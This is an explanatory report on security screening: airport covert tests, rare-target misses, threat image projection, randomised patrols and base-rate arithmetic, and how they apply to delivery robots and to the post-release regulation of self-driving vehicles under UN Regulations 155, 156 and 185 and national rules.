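A covert test measures the chance that officers will catch somebody who tries a particular method, and that chance depends heavily on how hard the tester makes the test. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues report in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* that auditors at one European airport hid real prohibited items in their bags in nearly 1,200 tests, and the screeners caught 79% of them. After allowing for the type of item and the checkpoint, the odds of detection in the most difficult tests were about an eighth of those in the easiest.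 The 79% therefore can't be compared directly with the 4% from the American tests to judge which screeners are better. The European airport also designed and ran its own tests, and the analysis covered only the X-ray position, whereas the American testers took on the whole checkpoint.

Tests also can't measure deterrence, which may be most of what screening achieves. A would-be attacker who expects a 50% chance of arrest may give up, even if officers would have caught only 5% of attempts. Testers know they won't go to prison, so their behaviour doesn't show how many real attackers are deterred. The rarity of attacks doesn't show this either, because attacks would also be rare if there were few would-be attackers to begin with.

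Keeping bad results secret can be reasonable as a deterrent, since publishing them tells attackers that their chances are good. But secrecy is also part of the reason the 2025 report went unanswered. Deterrence is a weaker argument for secrecy with robots, because an attacker who tampers with one from another country risks only losing access to it and can try again the next day, whereas someone who carries a bomb to a checkpoint risks arrest on the spot.

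### Why people miss rare things

Baggage screeners look for items that almost never appear. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues tested whether rarity alone makes people miss targets. Volunteers searched images somewhat like X-rayed bags and missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did.

A later experiment, Fleck and Mitroff's *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, replicated this result but challenged the usual explanation. Twenty young adults looked for a tool among pictures of toys, fruit, clothing and birds. Each person saw 1,400 displays, in blocks where a tool was present 50%, 10% or 2% of the time. Half of the volunteers could not change their answers, and they missed 10%, 19% and 31% of the tools respectively. The other half could press a key to reverse their previous answer, and they missed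 4%, 10% and 10%. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that people had often seen the tool but had already pressed the "absent" key out of habit.

They reported no significant effect of target rarity in the group that could correct itself. But that group had only ten people, and its miss rate still rose from 4% to 10% when targets were rare, so the study could easily have failed to detect a moderate effect. Eye-movement studies also suggest that hasty key presses explain only some of the misses. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people look at fewer objects in each image when targets are rare, and they can't correct a miss if they never looked at the object.

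Fleck and Mitroff tested students sorting pictures of hammers, and they fairly call the link to real baggage screening "tenuous". However, Wolfe's group later found that newly trained airport screeners miss items more often when those items are rare. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of a mobile game about airport security spotted only 27% of the illegal items that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, against 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time. Lack of practice may explain some of that gap, since players had seldom seen the rarest items. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* describes an experiment that didn't find this effect of rarity, perhaps because the task was too easy.

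*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites the 95% failure rate from the 2015 covert tests as an example of how often baggage screeners miss rare targets. This reads too much into the figure. Roth blamed human error, but often this was a simple failure to follow protocol, which is different from overlooking an item on a screen. The 2017 inspectors also faulted equipment and procedures.

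### Planting false threats

Wolfe's group tried seven ways to reduce the misses, including slowing people down and having two people search together. The only one that helped was inserting bursts of frequent targets and telling people whether they had answered correctly, but it also increased false alarms. Hopkin reports in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* that when the group gave airport screeners such a burst, the screeners kept detecting more of the targets after they became rare again.

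Airports test screeners during their normal work with a method called threat image projection. The X-ray system inserts a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb into the picture of a real passenger's bag. If the screener presses the alarm button, the system immediately shows whether the threat was a stored image. If the screener lets the bag through, the system records a miss. Under EU rules, screeners whose detection rate falls too low must retrain and pass a test before they return to the X-ray screen.

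Buser and colleagues analysed 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners over four years. Screeners who found more of the planted images also did better in covert tests with real items. An increase of one standard deviation in the planted-image score raised the odds of passing a test by nearly half. The score therefore reflects screeners' ability to detect real threats, but it overstates that ability because they found planted threats more often than real ones.

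It also takes a lot of data to judge one screener. In the first six months of the study, a screener had to see 93 planted images before the score met the usual minimum standard of reliability. By the last six months, it took 189 because most scores had bunched near the top. The researchers couldn't tell whether screeners had become more skilled or had learned to recognise the stored images.

Screeners may recognize planted images as fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 professional screeners rated 600 planted images and judged that about a third contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for loose items in a tray and 8% for bags.

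There is less evidence that planting threats makes screeners more alert. The airport planted threats in 2.9% of bags, which is far above the natural rate but still low by laboratory standards. In the laboratory, people missed three in ten targets when targets appeared 2% of the time. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* tested a similar idea in cancer screening and found that adding planted cases didn't lead to more cancers being detected than having two people read each scan.

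Planting fake threats can backfire. Buser and colleagues warn that when a screener flags a suspicious shape and the system displays a message that nothing was planted, the screener may assume the bag is harmless. The message actually means that any threat in the bag is real. They recommend frequent covert tests with real objects, partly to keep screeners from thinking that every threat is an exercise.

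### Random patrols at Los Angeles airport

Police at Los Angeles airport couldn't watch every road and terminal at once, so they had to choose which to cover. They used to alternate, opening a vehicle checkpoint one day and closing it the next. Anyone who watched for a week could work out when to drive in without being checked.

In August 2007 the police began using a program called ARMOR to schedule the checkpoints, and in November they began using it for the dog patrols too. In *Deployed ARMOR Protection*, Pita, Jain and colleagues treat the problem as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other observes it before choosing a response. The police move first by setting the probability of each patrol. The program calculates the probabilities that leave the police best off, on the assumption that attackers know these probabilities and will pick the target that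 suits them best. The calculation uses estimates of the damage an attack would do at each place, the chance of catching the attacker there, and the kinds of attacker the police expect.

Pita and colleagues give an example with two checkpoints and three roads, A, B and C, where C matters much less than the others. The program might cover A and B on 70% of days, A and C on 15%, and B and C on 15%. Roads A and B would then each have a checkpoint 85% of the time, and C 30% of the time. An attacker who learned these percentages would not know which road had no checkpoint on a given morning. Choosing each pair of roads with equal probability would also be unpredictable, but it would cover each road two-thirds of the time and waste effort on C.

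In the researchers' model, three dog teams on a weighted schedule protected the airport better than six teams assigned to terminals with equal probability. This result depends on the model's estimates and on attackers reasoning as the researchers assumed. At the real airport, police made several arrests at checkpoints that ARMOR had scheduled, mostly of people trying to bring weapons in by car. Pita and colleagues point out that this wasn't a controlled experiment. The old routine might have caught the same cars, and nobody measured whether attackers stayed away.

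### Trusted travellers

Risk-based screening gives more attention to some people than to others, as ARMOR does with places. Under TSA's PreCheck programme, travellers who pass a background check in advance get a lighter physical check, which leaves officers more time for everyone else.

Critics object that attackers can exploit a system that gives some passengers lighter checks. A group could recruit somebody with a clean record, or send several members on innocent trips to find out who gets the lighter check, then give that person the weapon. Random extra searches make this strategy riskier, because even a trusted traveller might be searched. Similarly, if robots with two clean years were inspected less often, an attacker who knew the policy would target those robots.

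Trust also has to end promptly when the facts change. Auditors found that TSA had failed to enforce its own vetting rules at about 20 airports (Newhouse, 2026, *Airport workers got security badges before TSA completed background checks, watchdog finds*). Some workers kept active badges for months after notices that should have disqualified them.

### A thousand false alarms

Suppose that one vehicle in 100,000 is compromised, meaning that an attacker has altered it or taken control of it. A check detects 99% of compromised vehicles and wrongly flags 1% of sound ones. For every compromised vehicle, the check will flag about 1,000 sound ones (1% of 99,999), so a flagged vehicle is still about 99.9% likely to be sound.

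Airports face the same arithmetic and deal with it by checking in stages. As *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* explains, a screener decides within seconds whether a bag might contain a threat. Only suspicious bags go on to a slower search, typically by hand and with equipment that detects traces of explosives. Suppose that a detailed inspection of a vehicle also detects 99% of compromises but wrongly condemns only one sound vehicle in 1,000. In a population of ten million vehicles, the numbers would be:

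| | Compromised vehicles | Sound vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 100 | 9,999,900 |
| Flagged by the quick check | 99 | about 100,000 |
| Still flagged after the detailed inspection | 98 | about 100 |

About half of the vehicles that fail both checks are compromised, so it makes sense to take all of them off the road. The inspectors have examined only 1% of the vehicles in detail. If each inspection takes an hour, this saves 9.9 million hours compared with inspecting every vehicle, though 100,000 hours is still a lot of work for one round.

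The calculation assumes that the two checks make their mistakes independently. If a scratched lens triggers the quick check and also confuses the detailed one, many more sound vehicles will fail both. The quick check also limits how many attacks the two checks can catch together, because vehicles that pass it never reach the inspectors. If an attacker can get past it 95% of the time, as the testers did at the airports, even a perfect inspection afterwards will catch at most 5% of the attacks. The 99% figure in the example therefore has to be established by testing against people who are trying to defeat the checks.

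For a small operator, the problem is that staff get used to false alarms. The supermarket's forty robots, checked every morning with a 1% false alarm rate, would produce a false alarm every two or three days. If one check in 100,000 involved a compromised robot, a real case would come up about once every seven years, after roughly a thousand false alarms. The person on duty that morning would be unlikely to take it seriously.

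The assumption that one in 100,000 robots is compromised is doubtful for machines that share software, because they also share its flaws. The fleet might have no compromised robots for years and then have forty at once. A single alarm would still be weak evidence of a compromise, but thirty-nine simultaneous alarms would be hard to explain as false alarms.

### Screening a robot

A check before each trip would suit a delivery robot well, since the robot returns to a depot and the check could be automatic. The rare-target effect doesn't affect software that compares the robot's program with the approved version, but it matters for the people who review the alarms, watch the camera feeds or decide whether an odd stop in the street requires a visit.

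Planted cases could keep those people in practice. The maker could insert a simulated intrusion into the monitoring data a few times a month and record whether the operator responded. The airport experience suggests that the simulated cases should look like real ones and change often. It also suggests that an operator who learns that an alarm wasn't an exercise should have a fixed procedure to follow, so that nobody treats the news as reassurance. A company with two operators would need years to collect a hundred responses from each, so it could learn something about its procedures from the results but little about either person.

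Unannounced tests should be run by someone independent of the operator. The tester might put a device on a robot while it waits at a kerb, or try to send it a forged command, and see whether anybody notices. The operator shouldn't know the date or recognise the tester. Somebody must also have the power to make the operator fix what the tester finds. The American airport tests fell short most clearly on this last point.

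Suppose the supermarket has the resources for one detailed inspection per robot every 30 days. If the date is fixed, an attacker can remove the evidence the night before and put it back afterwards. If each robot instead has a one-in-thirty chance of inspection every day, the attacker can't plan around it, but about 36% of the robots will go a whole month without one. A sensible compromise is to inspect each robot on a random date within each month and add some extra random inspections, so that an attacker can't assume a robot inspected on the third will go uninspected for the rest of the month. As in the Los Angeles approach, robots that can open street doors should get more of the extra inspections.

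### Where the comparison breaks down

Every passenger's bag is different, so airport officers have to check each one. If forty robots run the same software, a laboratory can do most of the checking once by spending weeks attacking that version. The morning check then only has to confirm that each robot is running it, for example through remote attestation, a cryptographic proof of which software a device has loaded. Somebody still has to inspect each robot for physical damage or an added transmitter.

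This shortcut also creates a weakness, because a check against the approved version can't find a flaw in that version. The recalled Jeeps would have passed such a check every day, since their flaw was in the approved software.

Airport screening also relies on walls. Passengers who have passed the checkpoint stay in a closed area with other screened passengers until their flight leaves, so the result of the check remains useful for several hours. A connected robot leaves the depot and spends the day within reach of a mobile network. A remote attacker doesn't have to enter the depot and can take control of the robot within minutes of its morning check. The next morning's check may find the intrusion if the attacker leaves traces, but the attacker needs only a few seconds to open a street door with the robot before then.

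## What must makers of self-driving vehicles do after release?

Vehicle law requires manufacturers to monitor their whole fleet, rather than screen each self-driving car daily, and to report to an authority that audits them every few years. The main security duties come from two United Nations regulations, No. 155 on cybersecurity and No. 156 on software updates, which apply to ordinary cars as well as automated ones. Separate and mostly newer rules cover crashes and driving behaviour. A manufacturer can satisfy one set of rules and fail the other, since an attacker may steal data or unlock doors without causing a crash, and most crashes involve no attacker.

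### A certificate for the company and an approval for the car

The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) hosts WP.29, the forum where governments negotiate vehicle regulations. Under a 1958 agreement, countries that apply one of these regulations recognise each other's approvals under it. *Cross-Boundary Vulnerability Management for SDVs* (2026), a paper on how carmakers and suppliers handle software flaws, notes that one of these regulations, No. 155, became compulsory for newly registered cars, vans, buses and lorries in the EU on 7 July 2024.

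UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) requires two approvals. First, an authority audits the manufacturer's cybersecurity management system, which is the set of processes and responsibilities the company uses to handle the risk of attack. Manufacturers often build this system around an engineering standard, ISO/SAE 21434. If the system passes, the company gets a certificate that lasts at most three years. Second, each vehicle design needs type approval, which normally requires a valid certificate. For designs first approved before July 2024, a manufacturer that could show it had been impossible to develop the vehicle under such a system only had to demonstrate that it had considered security adequately.

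For type approval, the authority checks the manufacturer's documents and then tests a sample of the protections on a vehicle, concentrating on the risks that the manufacturer's own assessment rates as high. This saves effort, but a risk that the manufacturer underrates is less likely to be tested. Boeing's assessment of MCAS caused a similar problem. An annex limits the problem by listing threats that every assessment must consider, including dishonest employees with access to the company's servers, false satellite signals, infected USB sticks and the deletion of a vehicle's event logs.

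### Monitoring and the yearly report

The management system must cover vehicles after their first registration. The manufacturer must be able to use vehicle data and logs to detect attacks, and must keep checking whether its protections still work against newly discovered threats. This duty would have covered the flaw in the Jeep's radio. Monitoring must also respect the privacy of owners and drivers, particularly their right to consent, so a manufacturer may get much less data from some cars than from others.

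At least once a year, the manufacturer reports the results to the authority, including any new attacks, and confirms that its protections are still effective. The authority must verify this information and can require the manufacturer to fix anything that isn't working. There is no fixed deadline for reporting a particular attack. For threats that need a response, the manufacturer must have processes that deal with them "within a reasonable timeframe".

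If these rules had applied to the Jeep, the authority should have heard of the radio's flaw by about January 2015, a year after the penetration test and six months before the public demonstration. That would have been an improvement, but the authority would still have had to decide whether eighteen months was a reasonable time for owners to wait, and the regulation contains no figure for this.

### What withdrawal does

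The authority may check at any time that a company still meets the requirements, and must withdraw its certificate if it doesn't. However, under the paragraph on inadequate reports, the authority "may decide" to withdraw the certificate. When a certificate expires or is withdrawn, the authority reconsiders the vehicle types that depended on it. It may withdraw their type approvals, but doesn't have to, if the vehicles no longer meet the conditions.

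Losing an approval mainly stops the manufacturer from selling more vehicles of that type. UN Regulation No. 155 has no equivalent of an airworthiness directive for vehicles already sold, so national authorities have to use their general powers to order recalls. A manufacturer therefore has much less to lose from withdrawal of an approval once it has replaced a model than while that model is in production and selling well.

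Formally, the duties last until no vehicle of the type is in use. But in May 2026 Germany asked its partners what legal basis a UN regulation has for imposing duties after production ends, and what happens to vehicle safety if the manufacturer has gone out of business. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that summarises the negotiators' documents, lists this as a request for guidance. The concern about defunct manufacturers is fair, because an authority has nothing useful to withdraw from them.

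### Suppliers and fleet operators

Under UN Regulation No. 155, authorities approve whole vehicle types, not individual parts such as a modem or a driving computer. The carmaker must manage the risks from its suppliers. Britain has proposed a way to approve such parts separately, with further rules for installing them in vehicles that are already approved.

An operator that buys self-driving taxis and runs the service is the manufacturer's customer, and No. 155 does not define how to manage risks from customers. In April 2026 Britain pointed out that an attacker who broke into an operator's computers could send unauthorised requests to its vehicles. The planned rules for automated driving make this more serious because they allow an operator to switch off the driving system remotely. Britain wants manufacturers to assess these risks and tell operators what minimum security their workstations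 need.

The regulation makes the manufacturer examine its own servers in detail but sets no comparable requirement for a taxi operator's servers. This gap seems more important than most of the others because an operator's control room can command hundreds of cars, while the owner of a private car normally can't command any other car.

### Should one authority do both jobs?

A manufacturer can get its company certificate from one country's authority and its type approval from another's. Germany reported a case in which this caused trouble with both assessment and enforcement. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal to amend UN R155 and UN R156* (March 2026) would require the same authority to issue both.

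Suppose authority A certifies the company, authority B approves the car, and the yearly report shows that the company has been slow to fix flaws. Under the regulation, the report goes to "the Approval Authority", but it's unclear which one that is. Each authority has only half of the evidence, and A, the only one that can withdraw the certificate, doesn't know the car as well as B does.

Britain set out the objections in comments it submitted in April. A management system covers a manufacturer's entire organisation, and large manufacturers use several approval authorities, so the change would have "huge consequences" for them. No such rule applies to ISO 9001 and ISO 14001, the common standards for quality and environmental management. Britain suggested leaving the choice open for now and writing rules for authorities to exchange information.

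By 4 May, Britain had joined France, Germany, Luxembourg and the Netherlands in proposing the stricter version, under which an authority would have to refuse type approval if another authority had issued the manufacturer's certificate. Some manufacturers might then have to pay for several audits of the same organisation. But exchanging information would solve only part of the problem, because an authority that learned of a manufacturer's slow repairs still couldn't withdraw a certificate issued by another authority. ISO 9001 is also a weak comparison, because a factory's quality certificate doesn't usually carry a continuing duty to report attacks to the state.

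### How No. 156 treats an update

Manufacturers need a second certificate, for their software update management system. *Software updates*, from the Dutch vehicle authority RDW, explains that RDW or a technical service it designates audits the system. RDW issues the certificate for at most three years and keeps verifying compliance during that time. SecureWorld points out that passing under No. 155 doesn't count as passing under No. 156, because the practices differ.

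The manufacturer must assess every update before release, whether delivered wirelessly or by cable in a workshop. It has to record whether the update affects any system the approval covers, whether it adds or enables functions the vehicle lacked when approved, and whether the original test results still describe the vehicle. If the approval is unaffected, the manufacturer can release the update and keep the record. Otherwise, it must notify the authority, which either accepts that the existing approval still covers the vehicle or assesses the vehicle further, with new tests if necessary, before extending the approval.

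A manufacturer might have three updates ready. The first closes a security hole in the modem and changes nothing else, so it can go out that night, as security requires. The second changes how sharply the car steers to stay in its lane. The authority tested that behaviour, so the manufacturer has to show that the test results still hold or seek an extension of the approval. The third enables hands-free driving on motorways, which the car couldn't do when it was approved, so it needs approval under the rules for that function.

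A software identification number, the RXSWIN, helps an authority keep track of approved software. According to *UNECE R156*, a glossary by itemis, which sells compliance software, the number identifies a system's approved software configuration, and the manufacturer must be able to show at any time which software versions the number stands for. An update that leads to a new or extended approval gets a new number.

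Outsiders depend heavily on the manufacturer's classification of updates. If its engineers wrongly decide that an update doesn't affect the approval, the authority may learn of the mistake only at an audit or after an accident. But sending every update to an authority first would delay urgent security fixes, so some reliance on the manufacturer is hard to avoid. An authority could reduce the risk by having its own experts reclassify a few of the updates that the manufacturer judged not to affect the approval each year.

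No. 156 also requires manufacturers to protect the update process, because anyone who controls it can send software to every car at once. Manufacturers must ensure that updates are genuine and unaltered. A wireless update may run only while the vehicle is in a safe state, and a failed update must not leave the vehicle unusable. The manufacturer must also inform the user about the update.

Rules designed around approval before sale do not suit older vehicles well. A French proposal from April 2026 would let a manufacturer obtain, without repeating tests, an approval that distinguishes the software of cars already registered from that of new ones. The manufacturer could also obtain extensions of the approval for updates to registered cars after it had stopped making the model.

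### The automated driving rules of June 2026

UN Regulations Nos. 155 and 156 do not cover how well a self-driving car drives. On 24 June 2026, WP.29 approved two parallel texts that do. UN Regulation No. 185 applies under the 1958 agreement and works through type approval. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 has technical requirements aligned with those of No. 185, but applies under the 1998 agreement, which also includes countries without type approval, such as the United States. Twelve parties, including China, the EU, Japan, Britain and the United States, established the global regulation by consensus (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026).

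An automated driving system (ADS) must be free from unreasonable risk and drive at least as well as a competent and careful human, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). But the regulations set no accident rate or other number for this. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis, quotes requirements such as "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision". At a WP.29 meeting in March, Japan's representative said the drafts relied less on strict pass-or-fail tests than on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service, as GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports.

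Auditors assess the safety management system as they do the security one, by examining how the company works from development until after the vehicles are on the road. In the safety case, the manufacturer explains why a particular driving system is safe enough, with evidence from simulation, test tracks and public roads. The safety case must describe the operational design domain, including the types of road, weather, lighting and speeds. Manufacturers must also show that their simulations are credible.

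In-service monitoring is supposed to reveal errors in the safety case. Suppose a manufacturer argues that its taxis stop reliably for pedestrians at night in the rain, and supports this with 10,000 simulated crossings and 200 on a track. After release, the cars record several late stops on wet streets with bright shop signs. The manufacturer has to investigate these events, report those that qualify and reconsider the argument. If the simulation never included reflections from shop signs, the 10,000 successful runs were weaker evidence than the manufacturer thought, and it may have to remove some streets from the taxis' operating domain until it has improved the software.

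Reportable events fall into two classes, "critical" and "significant" occurrences. An onboard recorder stores safety-related data on what the driving system did. The manufacturer must make these data retrievable in a standard format and protect them from unauthorised access and manipulation.

That protection matters for security, but the reports mostly concern driving. If somebody tricks a car's camera into seeing an obstacle, the car may brake hard and cause a reportable event. The report would record the braking, and only further investigation could reveal the attacker. If the intruder only listens through the cabin microphone, there may be no driving event to report, so the manufacturer's monitoring under No. 155 has to detect the intrusion.

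### Is No. 185 in force?

Regulation No. 185 was still a draft in early December 2026, so no authority could grant an approval under it. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported after the June vote that the new rules should enter into force in roughly one month, but the legal notice for No. 185 contradicts this. The notice, dated 30 July, states that the Secretary-General received the draft on 28 July (United Nations, 2026). Countries then have six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of the parties to the 1958 agreement do so, the regulation is adopted and enters into force on the same day, around 30 January 2027.

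The global regulation has been on the UN's register since the June vote, but it doesn't bind manufacturers directly. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each party to the 1998 agreement is expected to begin its own process for adopting some or all of the text. A party that decides it can't do so gives its reason in writing. Sidley says the United States "almost certainly will not" write the regulation into its own rules, although the American delegation voted for it and helped lead the drafting.

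Negotiators have drafted a guidance document for interpreting the regulation, with report templates and thresholds for critical occurrences, but they don't expect to vote on it until March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

### Amendments before the first approval

Governments were already proposing changes in October 2026. The most important for security may be the European Commission's suggestion, from a meeting in Sydney, that manufacturers have an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at junctions where the traffic lights had gone dark. An attacker could cause the same kind of blockage with a malicious update, and a plan for moving several hundred stranded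 cars would be useful whatever had stopped them.

The Commission also wants measurable criteria for the reporting classes, and it wants monitoring results explicitly linked to corrective action and review of the approval. Both changes would fix weaknesses. Britain complained that the definition of a critical occurrence was logically inconsistent, that the templates used conflicting descriptions of damage, and that nothing required a record of remote shutdowns. Two manufacturers could therefore report the same event differently, or one might not report it at all. The missing record also matters for security, because investigators would want to know whether the operator or an intruder shut the car down.

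Another Commission paper tests signals that could warn of danger before a crash. It uses driving records containing 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at telling crashes from normal driving, and the estimated time to collision scored 0.832, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. But the records come from human drivers, who tend to crash for different reasons than software does, and short following distances would be a poor indicator of an intrusion.

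The Netherlands suggested an AI management system, a further set of audited company processes covering training data, testing and changes to models. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists avoiding the re-approval of model updates among the system's advantages. Skipping re-approval would be quicker, but it would also remove much of the checking of each new model version, and the audit would have to be very good to make up for that. Japan has raised a related concern about systems in which a single AI model handles everything from perception to decisions, because investigators may struggle to reproduce an error or find its cause.

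### Europe, Britain and China

The EU already has its own rules for fully automated vehicles, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which cover vehicles that carry people or goods within a predefined area, vehicles that run between fixed points, and automated valet parking. Under the scheme that made these vehicles possible, a manufacturer could register no more than 1,500 of each type a year. This limit partly substitutes for in-service checking, because it restricts how many vehicles a hidden flaw can affect while evidence accumulates.

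In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) allowed unlimited numbers of self-driving vehicles, but only for valet parking. In this mode, the vehicle may not exceed 30 km/h. Any outside information it relies on, such as data from car park sensors, must be available, compatible and secure. The manufacturer remains solely responsible for compliance, even when another company runs the car park. The operating manual must include a process for assessing planned changes to the place where the vehicle operates. Such a process might have caught the supermarket's decision to let its delivery robots open apartment doors.

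Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 puts more weight on the period after release. A vehicle needs authorisation as self-driving in addition to ordinary type approval, and a named company is responsible for how it drives. The government can demand information from that company, order it to correct problems and fine it. It can also change, suspend or withdraw the authorisation if the vehicles stop driving safely and legally. The Act makes it a crime to give false safety information or withhold safety information in certain circumstances, and it provides for inspectors to investigate incidents to find their causes rather than to assign blame. In 2025 the government said it aimed to have the whole system running in the second half of 2027, so there is little record yet of how the in-use powers work. Those powers mainly concern driving. An intrusion that affected the driving could justify a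 suspension, but routine security monitoring still falls under UN Regulations Nos. 155 and 156.

China has its own mandatory standards, GB 44495 on vehicle cybersecurity and GB 44496 on software updates. They resemble the two UN regulations but have more specific technical requirements and tests. They have applied to new vehicle types since January 2026, and types approved earlier must comply by January 2028. Manufacturers must also file over-the-air updates with the authorities before sending them out, so the state learns of changes earlier than it would under No. 156. In January 2026, China told its partners that it was preparing a national driving safety rule based on the global text, with additional and more detailed provisions.

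### Self-certification and crash reports in the United States

American manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, which do not cover network security. NHTSA's cybersecurity guidance is voluntary. After release, the agency relies on its power to investigate defects and seek recalls, as it did with the Jeep, and on an order requiring crash reports.

NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) sets out a crash-reporting order that dates from 2021 and binds only the manufacturers and operators the agency names. It covers automated driving systems and driver-assistance systems that steer and control speed under a driver's supervision. A crash counts if the system was on at the time or within the 30 seconds before. The company must report a crash within five days of learning of it if someone was killed or taken to hospital, an airbag went off, or a pedestrian,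 cyclist or other vulnerable road user was struck. For automated systems, the same deadline applies if a vehicle needed towing. Less serious crashes that involve an automated system and damage property go into a monthly report if the damage is expected to exceed $1,000, no other vehicle was involved, or the automated vehicle hit something rather than being hit.

These criteria are much clearer than the UN definitions that Britain criticised, and a company's deadline starts even if it hasn't verified the allegation. The agency has used the reports in many investigations and plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation. It estimates that companies will spend 19,208 hours a year on the reports.

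As a security measure, though, the order has large gaps. A "crash" requires physical impact, so if an attacker stopped a hundred taxis in a city, the operator would not have to report it under the order unless something hit one of them. An attacker who switched off the driving system a minute before an impact could also leave the crash outside the 30-second window. NHTSA rejected requests to add near-misses because of the burden on companies. That may be reasonable for an early warning of defects, but the order shouldn't be relied on to detect intrusions.

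The counts have limits even for comparing safety. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out that a company has more chances to crash if it drives more miles or in harder places. An operator that reports 40 crashes may be safer than one that reports 10 if it drove ten times as far. Several reports can also describe one crash, and early reports may contain unverified information.

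NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving and will take comments until at least 31 July 2027. The fifteen possible topics include safety cases, remote assistance and monitoring after deployment, but none has cybersecurity in its title.

The 2026 inquiry into Tesla's Cybercab, a two-seat car designed without a steering wheel or pedals, is a current test of self-certification. Many federal standards are written for cars with a driver at the controls. A manufacturer that omits the controls must either determine for itself that the car still meets every applicable standard or obtain an exemption, which normally covers no more than 2,500 vehicles a year. The government can later challenge a manufacturer's decision that its car complies. Even a finding that the car complies would not be evidence that it resists attack.

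The main differences look like this:

| | Security after release | Crashes and driving after release | Main power to stop use or sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Continual monitoring, yearly report, assessment of each update | Safety management over the vehicle's life; 1,500 a year per type, except valet parking | Withdraw approval; order a recall |
| Britain | Nos. 155 and 156 | In-use powers in the 2024 Act, not yet fully in operation | Suspend or withdraw authorisation |
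| China | National standards; filing of wireless updates | National rule based on the global text in preparation | Refuse market access; order a recall |
| United States | Voluntary guidance; defect powers | Five-day and monthly crash reports | Federal recall; state permits |

### How Cruise lost its permits

American states can go further than the federal government by requiring a permit to run driverless cars. On 2 October 2023 a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car also hit her and stopped. It then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over.

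California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and public service on 24 October, with immediate effect. It judged that the cars were unsafe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The DMV said that the video it saw the day after the crash ended when the car first stopped, and that officials learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise replied that it had shown them the whole video. A law firm that Cruise hired found that employees had tried to play all of it, but that a poor internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing it properly. The firm also found that nobody had mentioned the dragging aloud.

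Apart from the dispute over the video, Cruise also omitted the dragging from its crash reports to NHTSA, and in 2024 it agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. Later that year it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report and paid a further $500,000. Two days after the suspension, Cruise stopped driverless service in other states too, and in November 2023 it recalled the software in 950 cars. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

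The permit let the California DMV stop the service without first proving a defect in the vehicle, a power federal regulators lacked. The DMV could also take smaller steps. In August 2023, after a Cruise car and a fire engine collided, it had asked Cruise to halve its active fleet, and Cruise had agreed. But the suspension took 22 days to impose and applied only in California, and the cars elsewhere stopped only because Cruise chose to stop them.

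The case is less encouraging for security. California requires applicants to certify that their vehicles meet industry standards for resisting and detecting cyberattacks, so the state again relies at first on the company's own statement. The dragging came to light partly because a woman was injured, many people saw it and a second agency had the video. An intrusion that hurt nobody might leave evidence only in the company's logs. Authorities shouldn't assume that a company willing to leave a dragged pedestrian out of a crash report would voluntarily report an intrusion.

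### The individual car

Almost all of these duties concern the company, the design or the fleet, but someone also has to find individual cars with a loose sensor or altered software. Many countries already require periodic roadworthiness tests, in which an inspector checks brakes, tyres and lights. The CERTAIN project, which studied how automated vehicles are assessed, found that assessing them in use is still at the conceptual stage and that periodic inspections were not designed for them.

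An inspector can see a cracked camera cover but can't tell from a few minutes in a garage whether the car would recognise a cyclist at dusk. Inspections are also infrequent. The EU minimum for ordinary cars is a first test after four years and another every two years after that, and a car might receive dozens of software updates between tests.

The software identification number offers a modest improvement. No. 156 requires that an inspector can read it through a standard socket in the vehicle, so a garage could compare it with the manufacturer's record and find cars that had missed an important change. But security fixes that don't affect the approval need not change the number, so a car could show the correct number and still lack a recent fix. The manufacturer has to protect the number from tampering, but the car itself reports it, so an attacker who controls the car's computer may be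 able to make it report the expected number.

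## How can a vehicle or robot be checked while in service?

Some checks are stronger than reading the software number a car reports, but each covers only part of the problem, so a machine can pass any one of them and still be open to attack. One shows which program a machine has loaded, others show whether it contains a known flaw or is behaving oddly, and others control what an update can change.

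### Which software has it loaded?

For remote attestation, a device starts gathering proof of its software as it powers up. Each piece of software measures the next before running it by computing a hash, a short number that changes if even one character of the code changes. A security chip called a Trusted Platform Module combines these measurements into values that depend on what loaded and in what order, as *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) explains. Software that loads later can add to this record but can't erase it.

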